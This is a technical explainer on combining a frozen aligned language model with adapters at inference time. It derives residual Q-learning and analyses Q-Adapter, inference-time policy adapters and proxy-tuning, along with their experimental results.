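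**Q̂(s, a) = r2(s, a) + γ · α̃ · log Σₐ′ exp( [ Q̂(s′, a′) + λα1 · log π1(a′|s′) ] / α̃ )**

Everything on the right-hand side is available: the new reward, the aligned model's probabilities and Q̂ itself. This gives an update rule. Start with a guess for Q̂, compute the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess and repeat. (In control problems, where an action can have several outcomes, the future term is an average over them. Adding a token to a text has only one outcome.)

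The combined model chooses tokens in proportion to exp(Q̃ / α̃). Rewriting Q̃ in the same way and dropping the term that is equal for all tokens gives

**π̃(a|s) ∝ exp( [ Q̂(s, a) + λα1 · log π1(a|s) ] / α̃ )**

This is the formula for adding an adapter's scores to the aligned model's log-probabilities, with Q̂ as the adapter. The entropy weight α1 appears in both formulas only in the product λα1, which is the weight *w*, so α1 doesn't need to be known separately.

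To check the rule on the counterexample, set *w*, α̃ and γ to 1. For the last token, Q̂ is just the adapter's log-probability. For the first token,

Q̂(A) = log 0.5 + log(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = −2.41

Q̂(B) = log 0.5 + log(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = −1.39

The aligned model gives A and B equal probability, so the gap of 1.02 decides the choice, and A gets 0.265 as it should.

So choosing one token at a time is not in itself the problem. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for any setting where each action has only one outcome and γ is 1. If every choice follows the soft-optimal rule, the probability of a whole sequence is proportional to exp(total reward / entropy weight). For a sequence that stops partway, the total also includes the soft value of the point it has reached.

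If the adapter is an ordinary language model, its log-probabilities equal a soft Q-function up to a constant. They do reflect what comes later, but incorrectly, as if the adapter were going to write the rest of the reply alone. After A, it would write y nine times out of ten, with no conflict. The residual Q-function instead reflects a future in which both models choose the tokens.

### Experiments on four control tasks

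To learn Q̂, Li, Tang and colleagues train a network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides of the update rule, using steps recorded while the policy acts. They tested the method on four simulated tasks:

- **CartPole.** A cart has to balance a pole for 500 steps. The basic reward is one point per step, minus a penalty for tilt. The add-on reward penalises distance from the centre of the track.
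- **Continuous Mountain Car.** A car has to climb out of a valley. It earns 100 points at the top and loses points for the energy it uses. The add-on reward penalises every push in the negative direction.
- **Highway.** A car earns one point per step and up to 0.4 more for speed, and loses half a point for a collision. The add-on reward is up to half a point per step for keeping to the rightmost lane.
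- **Parking.** The basic reward penalises the difference between the car's state and the target parking position. The add-on reward takes off a point for each step in which the car touches the boundary of a parking slot.

The table gives average rewards over 4,000 attempts, starting from old policies trained by reinforcement learning on the basic reward alone. The last column gives the results for a policy trained with both rewards known.

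| Task | Reward | Old policy | Residual Q-learning | Both rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Basic | 427.2 | 425.7 | 425.3 |
| | Add-on | −31.1 | −11.2 | −10.7 |
| Mountain Car | Basic | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| | Add-on | −4.2 | −3.8 | −2.8 |
| Highway | Basic | 44.7 | 42.2 | 42.0 |
| | Add-on | 9.2 | 19.4 | 19.5 |
| Parking | Basic | −7.1 | −7.6 | −6.8 |
| | Add-on | −1.55 | −0.03 | −0.38 |

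The customised policies improved on the new preference in every environment and lost little on the old task. In Parking, the share of attempts without touching a boundary rose from 58% to 96%, while the rate of successful parking fell only from 99.1% to 98.7%. On the sum of the two rewards, residual Q-learning did as well as a method with full knowledge of both in CartPole and Highway. It achieved about 70% of the available improvement in Parking, but only about a third in Mountain Car.

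Li, Tang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to errors in the networks. CartPole and Highway have only a few possible actions, so a program can compute the combined policy exactly from Q̂ and the old policy. The other two have continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and need another network to approximate the combined policy. Language models are like CartPole and Highway in this respect because softmax can cover the whole vocabulary, although a vocabulary is much larger than Highway's five actions.

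The experimenters also had an advantage over an outsider because they had trained the old policies themselves. This let Li, Tang and colleagues set *w* equal to the old policy's entropy weight, which makes λ exactly 1.

Li, Tang and colleagues also tried a shortcut, which they call greedy. It adds the old policy's log-probabilities to a soft Q-function for the add-on reward alone. They describe this as replacing the optimal Q-function for the summed reward with the sum of two separately optimal ones, which is also what multiplying two next-token distributions does. In Mountain Car the shortcut made little difference, with 39.5 negative pushes per attempt instead of 37.9. In Parking, the greedy policy parked successfully only 84% of the time and avoided the boundaries in 70% of attempts, against 99% and 96% for residual Q-learning. In one example they show, the greedy car gets stuck on the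 way to its slot. Of all the published results here, this is the most direct evidence that the approximation can hurt performance, though it comes from a parking simulator, not text.

### Why learn only the residual?

Maximising w · log π1 + r2 has the same optimum (see the previous section), so a company could use this sum as an ordinary reward in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Li, Tang and colleagues tried this in Parking, and the algorithm failed to find a policy that could park. They suggest it failed because the network had to learn the old policy's log-probabilities, a complicated function, as part of its Q-function. Residual Q-learning takes these log-probabilities directly from the old policy and learns only the rest of the Q-function. A reward with a KL penalty also failed in Parking. These tests used one algorithm in one environment with four random seeds, so they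 show only that the form of the problem can affect learning.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) illustrates why the old policy has to stay in the objective. A human supervisor presses an emergency stop when a machine behaves unacceptably, and the new reward is −1 for every stop. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor stopped the lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, but the lander did land when residual Q-learning was used on top of the old policy.

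The old policy is also the main limitation. Li, Tang and colleagues repeated their experiments with old policies trained only by imitation. In Parking, the imitator succeeded 71% of the time, and customisation raised this to 84%, apparently because staying inside the lines guided the car to its slot. In Highway, customisation lowered success from 96% to 93%. They warn that the customised policy visits situations that the old policy rarely saw, where the old policy's probabilities may be a poor guide to the old reward. A language model has the same problem when an adapter pushes the reply into text that the aligned model would rarely write.

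Training Q̂ for text also needs a source for r2, which people often judge only once the reply is complete. The update rule can propagate a final score back to the first token one step at a time, but Q-Adapter instead learns the residual Q-function from preference pairs.

### Planning instead of training

A program that can simulate the results of its actions can estimate Q̂ when needed, without further training. Li, Tang and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from repeated simulations. From the edge of the tree, the old policy chooses the actions, and the program adds up the new reward they earn. The update rule then carries the results back to the current choice.

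In Highway, the planner used 150 simulations and searched six steps ahead. It scored 42.7 on the basic reward and 19.2 on the add-on reward, about the same as the trained version. However, it used a perfect simulator of the traffic, which no real car has.

Generating text doesn't require such a simulator, because the result of adding a token is always known. But with these settings, a language model might have to generate up to 900 simulated tokens for each token of the reply. A six-token search is also too short to show whether an answer will end with a hacking app, and a longer search would require more computation.

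Wang, Li and colleagues extended planning to continuous actions and used it to make GT Sophy, a champion-level agent for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, obey extra constraints. Their planner adds random noise to a planned series of actions, scores the variants on r2 + w · log π1, and takes a weighted average. This version does not carry over directly to text, because words cannot be averaged.

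### Correcting the local rule by sampling

A program can also keep the token-by-token rule and correct its mistakes as they appear. Chan and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo. The program writes several replies, called particles, at once and extends each using the local product. Each particle has a weight, which the program multiplies at each token by the step total that the local rule discards.

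When the weights become too uneven, the program resamples the particles. It draws a new set from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which copies promising partial replies and drops poor ones, and then makes the weights equal again.

Suppose that five of ten particles start with A and five with B. By the second token, each A particle has a weight of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, and each B particle has a weight of 0.25. The A particles hold 0.45 of a total weight of 1.70, or 26.5%, which is the exact answer. The ten weighted particles are about as informative as 8.2 equally weighted ones. Chan and colleagues resample when this effective number falls below 90% of the particle count, which is 9 here, so the program would resample.

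The method converges to the exact product as the number of particles grows, but with a finite number some error remains. It also lowers the weight of A only when the conflict appears, which in a long reply may be hundreds of tokens after the opening. By then, repeated resampling may have left only particles that share the same opening, and reweighting them can't bring back the alternatives. An estimate of the future would help here too, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier work that trains functions to guide particles towards high-value completions.

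Ten particles require roughly ten times the computation of a single reply, since both models have to process every particle. The particles can run in parallel, so the delay need not grow as much. If the two models tokenize text differently, Chan and colleagues work with bytes instead, which takes more steps and more computation per step. A chat service would also have to wait to show the user the opening words safely, because resampling might still discard them. Liu and colleagues chose token-by-token decoding partly to avoid such a delay.

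It is unclear whether the correction is worth the extra computation for preferences. Chan and colleagues combined pairs of prompts or pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With ten particles, the combinations generally beat the better of their two members at writing database queries, solving maths problems, sorting words and producing structured data, but not at multiple-choice questions. When the combination was a product of the two distributions, accuracy was mostly higher the more closely the exact distribution was approximated. All of these tasks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Chan and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or dialogue, where a company would be most likely to use a preference adapter.

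## How Q-Adapter learns from preference pairs

Resampling corrects the token-by-token rule while the program is writing, whereas Q-Adapter corrects it in advance by training an adapter whose scores already allow for the rest of the reply. Ideally these scores would equal the residual Q-function, which the update rule can compute from the new reward, r2. But a company with only preference pairs doesn't have r2. It could train a reward model on the pairs and then apply the update rule, but Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes extra computation and would carry the reward model's errors into the adapter. Their method instead trains the adapter directly on the pairs.

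### Reading a reward off the adapter's scores

Training needs the aligned model, the preference pairs, a network that scores tokens, and four settings. Two of these, the entropy weight α̃ and the discount factor γ, are familiar from the residual Q-function. The third, α0, is Li, Zhang and colleagues' name for the weight *w* = λα1 on the aligned model's log-probabilities. The fourth, β, sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. (It is not the β that many papers use for the entropy weight.)

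Write Qθ(s, a) for the score that the network gives token *a* after text *s*, where θ stands for the network's trainable weights. The combined model's soft value at *s* is then

Ṽθ(s) = α̃ · log Σₐ exp( [ Qθ(s, a) + α0 · log π1(a|s) ] / α̃ )

The update rule sets the residual Q-function equal to r2 plus the discounted soft value of the text that follows. Solving for r2 gives

**r2(s, a; θ) = Qθ(s, a) − γ · Ṽθ(s′)**

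Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed aligned model, each new reward r2 has exactly one residual Q-function and vice versa. Any set of scores therefore implies a new reward, the one for which those scores would be the exact residual Q-function. A program can then fit the scores to the preference pairs through the rewards they imply.

At each training step, the program takes a batch of pairs and computes Qθ and log π1 throughout both replies. It works out the implied reward of every token, adds these up to get a total R for each reply, and adjusts θ to lower

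loss = −log σ( R(preferred) − R(rejected) ) + β · Σ r2(s, a; θ)²

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which makes the first term the Bradley–Terry formula, and the last sum covers the tokens of both replies. After training, the program reads off the combined model from the same scores:

π̃(a|s) = softmax( [ Qθ(s, a) + α0 · log π1(a|s) ] / α̃ )

Neither reward needs its own network, because the original reward enters through π1 and the new one is a difference between quantities the program already has. DPO uses a similar substitution to avoid needing a reward model. Li, Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to Inverse Preference Learning, a 2023 method by Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, mainly for control tasks.

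### The penalty on large rewards

Without the squared term, the rewards could grow indefinitely. If the network can distinguish the preferred reply from the rejected one, widening the gap between their rewards always lowers the Bradley–Terry part of the loss, though by less and less.

The penalty also determines how a reply's total reward is divided among its tokens, which the pairs alone do not. With γ = 1, adding the same number to all the scores at one point in the text shifts reward from the previous token to the next one. The total stays the same, and so does the combined model, because the constant cancels in the softmax. Since the penalty squares each token's reward, it is smaller when the total is spread evenly. For example, four tokens with a reward of 1 each give a penalty of 4β, while a single token with a reward of 4 gives 16β.

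This makes the penalty much weaker for long replies. Suppose the network spreads the reward evenly and fits only one pair, with β at 0.1. If both replies are one token long, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.6 points, which gives the recorded preference a probability of 84%. If both are 100 tokens long, the best gap is about 5.2 points, and the probability is 99.5%.

### With equal weights, the loss is DPO

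The loss looks unlike DPO because it contains scores and soft values instead of probabilities of whole replies. The difference mostly disappears on adding up the tokens. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the combined model and rearranging gives

Qθ(s, a) = α̃ · log π̃(a|s) − α0 · log π1(a|s) + Ṽθ(s)

Substituting this into the implied reward gives

r2(s, a; θ) = α̃ · log π̃(a|s) − α0 · log π1(a|s) + Ṽθ(s) − γ · Ṽθ(s′)

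Now let γ be 1 and let the soft value be zero once the reply has ended. Each token subtracts the soft value that the next token adds, so only the one at the prompt remains:

**R(y) = α̃ · log π̃(y) − α0 · log π1(y) + Ṽθ(prompt)**

Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the gap R(preferred) − R(rejected). If α0 equals α̃, the remaining terms give the DPO loss with the aligned model as its reference model and α̃ as its entropy weight. Otherwise, they give a version of DPO with separate coefficients for the model being trained and the reference model.

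The aligned model from the two-token counterexample provides a check. It gives A and B equal probability, follows A with x nine times out of ten, and follows B with x and y equally often. In this example, the adapter scores A at 1, x after A at 2, and everything else at 0, and α̃ and α0 are both 1. The preferred reply is "A x" and the rejected one is "B y".

| | A x | B y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the first token | −0.91 | 0 |
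| Reward of the second token | 2.00 | 0 |
| **Total reward** | **1.09** | **0** |
| log π̃(y) | −0.33 | −2.01 |
| log π1(y) | −0.80 | −1.39 |
| **log π̃(y) − log π1(y)** | **0.47** | **−0.62** |

For each reply, the two bold rows differ by 0.62, the soft value at the prompt. The replies differ by 1.09 in both rows, so Q-Adapter's formula and DPO's both assign the recorded preference a probability of 75%.

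This identity holds for any scores, however badly trained, and doesn't require π1 to be optimal for any objective. The assumption that the aligned model came from RLHF matters for interpreting log π1 as a stand-in for r1, but it doesn't change the loss.

### Do the conditions hold?

The conference version of the paper sets γ to 1, as the derivation requires. In the first version, from July 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues used 0.99, which leaves 1% of every later soft value in the total. Those values depend on the general level of the scores, which doesn't affect the combined model.

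Zero is the natural soft value after the last token, because no reward can follow the end of a reply. The code has to enforce this, because the network also produces scores after the end token. If their soft value stayed in the sum, training could lower the loss by changing scores that are never used to sample a token. Replies longer than the 512-token limit cause a related problem, because they are cut off before the text ends. The training function printed in the first version takes the soft values as an input, so whether the value after the last token is zero depends on the code that prepares them.

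Unlike the paper's formula, the printed function also divides each total by the padded length of the batch, which can be up to 512 tokens. The two replies share this divisor, so the loss keeps its form, but both coefficients shrink. With the first version's α̃ of 0.1, the coefficient on log π̃ could be as low as 0.0002. The function's labels also appear to be reversed, because it raises the probability of the reply labeled as rejected. The trained models did become more harmless, so the replies were presumably passed in the opposite order during the experiments.

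The L2 penalty is the only part of the published loss that ordinary DPO lacks. It depends on individual token rewards, so it can't be written in terms of whole-reply probabilities.

### Is it a different kind of method?

The reduction to DPO weakens Li, Zhang and colleagues' argument that a KL penalty, unlike Q-Adapter, ties the new model to the old one only on the training data. On the training pairs, the original reward affects Q-Adapter's loss only through log π1 for the replies in those pairs, as it does in DPO.

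Q-Adapter keeps the aligned model's weights frozen, as LoRA fine-tuning does. It is closest to preference fine-tuning of a LoRA module, but it adds a fixed offset of α0 · log π1 to the module's output, uses two coefficients instead of one, and includes a penalty on token rewards. These differences could matter in practice, and the effect of the offset depends on the size of α0.

### The implementation

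The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model, as the aligned model, with α̃ = 1, α0 = 0.01, β = 0.1 and γ = 1. The adapter is a LoRA module of rank 8 with about 3 million trainable parameters. This count is consistent with attaching LoRA only to the query and value matrices, which help each token draw on earlier ones. That would take 3.4 million parameters, while attaching it to every linear layer would take about 21 million.

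Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on four consumer graphics cards (NVIDIA RTX 4090s) and stored the frozen weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. Three passes through the data took about 10 hours, with batches of 512 pairs. In the instructions published with their code, each card processes one pair at a time for Q-Adapter, two for DPO and four examples for supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that Q-Adapter needs more memory per pair, though they don't give measurements.

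Q-Adapter runs each token through the network twice, once with the LoRA module on and once with it off. Language models normally cache intermediate results, called keys and values, for earlier tokens so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text at every token. The LoRA module changes those results, so Q-Adapter needs two caches. For this model at 16-bit precision, each cache takes about 1 gigabyte per 8,000 tokens, so Q-Adapter needs about 2. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that caching both sets takes 25% less time than simply running both passes. They don't give a figure against a single fine-tuned model, the comparison a company would care about. If running two passes takes twice as long as running one, Q-Adapter would still take 50% longer than the single model.

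An ordinary LoRA module avoids this overhead because a developer can permanently add its matrices to the original weights. Doing the same with Q-Adapter would lose the separate output of π1.

### What an α0 of 0.01 leaves of the aligned model

The aligned model's explicit contribution to the choice between two tokens is the ratio of the probabilities it assigns them, raised to the power α0/α̃, which is 0.01 here. If the aligned model prefers one token to another by 100 to 1, this multiplies the combined odds by 100^0.01, or about 1.05. Even a preference of a million to one multiplies the odds by only 1.15, which the adapter can overturn with a score difference of 0.14.

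Yet the combined model starts out almost identical to the aligned model, because of the way LoRA begins. One of the two thin matrices in each added product starts at zero, so at first the module changes nothing and the network's scores are the aligned model's own logits. Adding 0.01 · log π1 to them gives

π̃(a|s) ∝ π1(a|s)^1.01

About 99% of the weight on log π1 comes from the adapter, and 1% from the term meant to preserve the aligned model.

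This depends on the adapter reusing the original output layer. In the first version, Li, Zhang and colleagues describe adding a linear output layer to the network, and a new layer would start from scratch. But a new trainable layer that maps 4,096 numbers to a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would have about 525 million parameters, far more than the 6 million they reported for that version or the 3 million they reported later. Their code also takes the scores from the network's ordinary logits.

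A company could therefore drop the second pass and merge the LoRA module into the weights, with nearly the same next-token probabilities. A 100-to-1 preference would contribute 5% less to the odds between two tokens, and smaller preferences would matter even less. These small differences could add up over a long reply, but the merged model would be an ordinary fine-tuned model that needs half the computation per token. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report trying this.

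### Where the retained ability comes from

Most of the abilities that the combined model keeps after training must come from the LoRA-modified network, which began as a copy of the aligned model and which training has changed only to a limited extent. With α0 at 0.01, the explicit term for the aligned model is too weak to restore a skill that the adapter has lost. If the trained adapter made a wrong digit 10 times as likely as the right one, an aligned model that made the right digit 1,000 times as likely as the wrong one would reduce the adapter's ratio only to about 9.3.

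The training objective also does little to protect these skills. Suppose r2 were zero for every reply, so that there was no new preference to learn. If α0 equaled α̃, the best combined model would be the aligned model itself, as in DPO. But with α0 at 0.01, it would give each reply a probability proportional to π1(y)^0.01, which makes all replies almost equally likely, including nonsense. Training on a limited set of pairs never reaches this optimum.

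But starting from the aligned model can't explain why Q-Adapter forgot less than the fine-tuned models in Li, Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, because those models also started from it and also used LoRA modules. The difference must come from how training changed the weights.

One possible reason is the larger α̃. The Bradley–Terry formula requires a gap of 2 points between the two replies for a probability of 88%. With DPO's entropy weight at 0.1, a common setting, training has to increase the difference between their log-probabilities by 20 from its value under the aligned model. With α̃ at 1, and ignoring the small α0 term, the difference under the combined model only has to reach 2. The aligned model already favours the preferred reply by that much in many pairs, so there is almost nothing to learn from them.

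Other pairs leave much more to learn. DPO starts with a gap of zero for every pair because the trained model and the reference model start out identical. Q-Adapter starts with a gap close to log π1(preferred) − log π1(rejected). Suppose the preferred reply has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and each token contributes −0.5 to the log-probability. The gap is then −50, and the loss is about 50, compared with 0.69 for DPO. Training would push hard to make the longer reply more likely than the shorter one, so a larger α̃ doesn't guarantee smaller changes. If the later experiments kept the first version's division by length, a gap of −50 would shrink to about −0.1, but the advantage of a large α̃ would disappear too.

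Some direct evidence supports the L2 penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained with β at 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy was better with the penalty than without it and varied little between 0.01 and 1. They also report that the penalty stabilised training. It probably helps by stopping the rewards, and with them the changes to the network, from growing too large. It doesn't pull the combined model towards the aligned one, since zero reward doesn't make the combined model equal to π1 at these settings.

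No published experiment isolates the explicit term. Doing so would require training with α0 set to zero, or running a trained adapter with and without the second pass. The smallest α0 that Li, Zhang and colleagues tried was 0.001, and none of the training commands they published with their code changes it.

### Testing other values of α0

Li, Zhang and colleagues varied α0 on HH-RLHF, a dataset with separate preferences for helpful and harmless replies. They first fine-tuned Llama with DPO on the helpful half to produce the aligned model, then trained Q-Adapter on the harmless half. This setup lets us estimate λ, which is usually unknown. If we treat Llama's earlier training as part of the starting point and assume the first DPO run used an entropy weight of 0.1, an α0 of 0.01 means that helpfulness counted a tenth as much as harmlessness.

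The table lists the values tried and what each implies. The second column shows how a 100-to-1 preference affects the combined model's odds. The last column shows how many points the α0 term contributes to the training gap if the aligned model's log-probabilities for the two replies differ by 50.

| α0 | Effect on the odds of a token | Effect on the training gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.58 | 5 |
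| 0.03 | × 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | × 1.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.003 | × 1.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | × 1.005 | 0.05 |

The Q-Adapter paper uses a language model as a judge to compare the replies with those of a model given supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Between 0.001 and 0.03, a larger α0 generally gave more helpful and less harmless replies, as the theory predicts. The paper describes the effect of α0 within a suitable range as small and uses 0.01 for most experiments. The second column suggests that any effect came mainly through training, because at these values the explicit term hardly changes which token the program draws.

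At α0 = 0.1 the pattern broke down. The Q-Adapter paper reports that training could be unstable at this value but doesn't explain why. One possible factor is that the adapter already starts with the aligned model's logits, so a larger α0 counts more of them a second time. At 0.1 the combined model starts from π1^1.1. At 1, where the loss matches DPO, it would start from π1 squared, whereas DPO itself starts from π1.

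However, a large α0 is not unstable in every setup. In the first version of the paper, α0 was 1 and α̃ was 0.1, so the explicit term was a thousand times stronger relative to α̃ than in the conference version. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested α0 values from 0.005 to 1 and scored the replies with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A value of 1 gave the most helpful and least harmless replies, while 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 all did well on harmlessness. They concluded that α0 was easy to tune and didn't mention instability. The two versions also differ in the Llama model, the LoRA rank and γ, so it's unclear which change made 0.1 a problem.

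### Why α0 is not a dial

α0 appears in the soft value as well as in the formula for the combined model, so it also affects the reward that training fits to the preference pairs. The adapter therefore learns token scores that depend on the aligned model influencing the rest of the reply with that particular weight. If a user raised α0 after training to get more of the old behaviour, as the formula seems to allow, the adapter would still be using scores learned for the original weight.

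In the two-token counterexample, with a weight of 1 on the aligned model, the residual Q-function scores A about 1.02 below B because A leads to a conflict between the two models. With a weight of 0.01, there is hardly any conflict to account for, and the scores are −0.71 for A and −0.70 for B. If a user then raises the weight to 1 without retraining, A gets a probability of 0.497 instead of the correct 0.265. Multiplying the two models token by token produces almost the same error.

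With a LoRA adapter, raising α0 also makes the aligned model's most likely words even more likely. For example, where training has left the scores unchanged and the aligned model gives "or" 67%, "but" 24% and "and" 9%, an α0 of 1 would change these to 87%, 12% and 2%, because the program would add the aligned model's log-probabilities to scores that already contain them. A user could offset this by raising α̃ as well, but α̃ is also part of the training target. The company has to retrain the adapter to get scores that match a new α0.

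## Adapters that are small language models

An adapter that is a separate small language model works outside the aligned model, unlike Q-Adapter's LoRA module. The published designs differ mainly in how the small model learns.

### Training the adapter through the product

Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, train the small model while it is already part of the combination. They need a frozen large model, a small language model with the same vocabulary, and a reward function that can score a finished text. Writing πA for the adapter's distribution, the combined model is

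**combined(token) = π1(token) · πA(token) / Z**

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight *w* on the aligned model is 1, and the adapter's score is its log-probability. In training, the combined model writes replies, the reward function scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the adapter to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The adapter learns from replies that both models generate together, so it can learn to avoid an opening that leads to a bad ending. Multiplying the probabilities of two separately trained models doesn't account for conflicts that appear later in the reply. In *Universal Reasoner*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for KL-regularised training. If the combined model reaches the optimum, the adapter's log-probabilities equal the residual Q-function divided by the entropy weight, apart from a constant at each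 position that doesn't affect the softmax.

Some models are too large or too expensive to run while training an adapter. Lu and colleagues therefore trained their adapter for GPT-3 with a stand-in, either the smaller GPT-2 or a GPT-2 they had trained to imitate GPT-3's replies. They then attached the finished adapter to GPT-3. They tested five tasks, using models that are now several generations old.

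| Task | Frozen model | Measure | Alone | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | GPT-2 Large | Worst toxicity in 25 samples | 0.527 | 0.138 |
| Avoid toxic text | GPT-3 | Worst toxicity in 25 samples | 0.275 | 0.101 |
| Use given keywords in order | GPT-3 | Correct sentences | 37.0% | 88.5% |
| Continue a news story | GPT-3 | Similarity to human text | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Reply safely to unsafe remarks | BlenderBot | Safety score | 0.53 | 0.78 |
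| Stick to given facts | BlenderBot | Faithfulness score | 10.3 | 76.6 |

On toxicity, the adapter beat fine-tuning all of GPT-2 with the same algorithm, which scored 0.196. But that adapter was a GPT-2 Large, so the combination had twice as many parameters and took 0.08 seconds per sentence instead of 0.03. On the keyword task, GPT-3 with the adapter also beat a fine-tuned GPT-3, which got 72.9% right.

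Several of these scores overstate the improvement a reader would notice, because the same automatic scorer provided the reward and measured the results. When people compared GPT-3's replies with and without the adapter, they judged the adapted reply less toxic in 18% of cases and the original less toxic in 5%.

The frozen model alone did not preserve the quality of the text. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only keyword use, fluency fell from 94.9 to 83.9. Rewarding only safety produced bland replies such as "I'm not sure", and rewarding only faithfulness produced copies of the source text. They fixed these problems by adding fluency, coherence or similar qualities to the reward. If the reward is strong enough, an adapter can learn to override the aligned model, so the reward or a KL penalty has to protect whatever the company wants to keep.

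### Adding reasoning to a frozen model

Kim and colleagues used the same product to teach a model mathematics. They froze Qwen2.5-3B and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter adapter with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. Training all three billion parameters of Qwen2.5-3B on the same reward gave 40.3%, and training the model with LoRA gave 38.5%.

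Some of this lead depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, and higher temperatures add randomness. On one test with Llama models, the combination beat the fully trained model by 6.8 points at temperature 0 and by 12.7 points at 0.6, the setting for the main results. Multiplying similar distributions favours predictable text, much as a lower temperature does, which may explain part of the difference. This effect can't explain most of the gain over the frozen model, because adding the 1.5B model before its training raised the Qwen average only to 35.2%.

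The adapters also improved larger models that they had not been trained with, but by less. The Qwen adapter raised a 14B model from 51.1% to 53.6%, and a Llama adapter raised an 8B model from 33.7% to 35.5%. Each had raised the 3B model it was trained with by about nine points. The larger models had less room to improve, but theory also predicts that an adapter will help less when paired with a different model, because the residual Q-function depends on what the frozen model is likely to write next.

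### The difference between two small models

A program can avoid training with the large model altogether by using two small models, one from before some tuning and one from after it:

**combined(token) ∝ π_large(token) · π_after(token) / π_before(token)**

This method adds the tuned small model's logits to the large model's and subtracts the untuned small model's. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy-tuning and trace the formula to a 2021 method for controlling attributes such as toxicity.

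If KL-regularised training took the small model to its optimum, the closed-form solution implies that the difference between the two small models' log-probabilities for a reply is the reward *r* divided by the entropy weight α, up to a constant. Multiplying the large model's probability for each reply by exp(r / α) gives the model that the same training would have produced at the larger size. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the formula also applies after supervised fine-tuning, because any tuned model is optimal for some reward.

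A company that wants to add caution to an aligned model should take a small model that is already aligned, train it on the caution pairs, and subtract the version from just before that training. If the "before" model were instead the small model from before any alignment, the difference would also include all of its training in helpfulness, and the combination would apply that training a second time.

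### When the small model's estimate transfers

Programs apply the formula one token at a time, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. For a single token, the difference includes both the reward and the change in soft value, which reflects how well the small untuned model would finish the reply. An exact calculation for the large model would use the change in soft value based on the large model's own completions.

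Suppose the reward is 2.3 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, with α at 1. The untuned small model is right 10% of the time, whether it starts with "First," and works through the problem or states a number at once. Tuning therefore favours neither opening, and the difference between the tuned and untuned small models for "First," is zero. The untuned large model is right 60% of the time after "First," and 20% after a number. Tuning it directly would multiply the odds of "First," by about 2.3, but the difference between the small models doesn't reflect this.

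The estimate should therefore transfer well when the reward depends on wording that both models can produce, such as a refusal or a polite opening, and badly when it depends on an ability that only the large model has. Liu, Han and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They steered the unaligned Llama 2 70B with 7B models from the same family. For the coding tests, the small tuned model was a 7B model specialized for Python.

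| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | Combination | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Maths word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Writing Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data science code | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

The combination also cut the share of toxic replies from 67% to zero, the same as direct tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues report that it closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models across five tests of instruction-following, maths, toxicity and truthfulness. On maths alone, it closed 77% of the gap at 13B and 53% at 70B, so it lost more of the benefit of tuning when the difference in size between the large and small models was greater.

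The 88% figure makes the combination look better than it is because it is measured from an untuned model, which can barely follow instructions. The tuned 7B model is a fairer baseline, since anyone who has it could use it alone. Measured from that baseline, the combination gained about 70% of what tuning the 70B model directly would have added on instructions, 31% on maths and 9% on Python functions. On data science, it did worse than the 7B model. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that general training at a larger scale adds little once a small model has specialised in a domain.

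Mitchell and colleagues use the small tuned model as their baseline. Across three model families, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the large tuned model's advantage over that baseline in factual accuracy, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. They conclude that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and helpfulness from tuning. GPT-4 scored the replies. Its judgments matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained a factual error, although the researchers sided with GPT-4 in 77% of the disagreements they checked.

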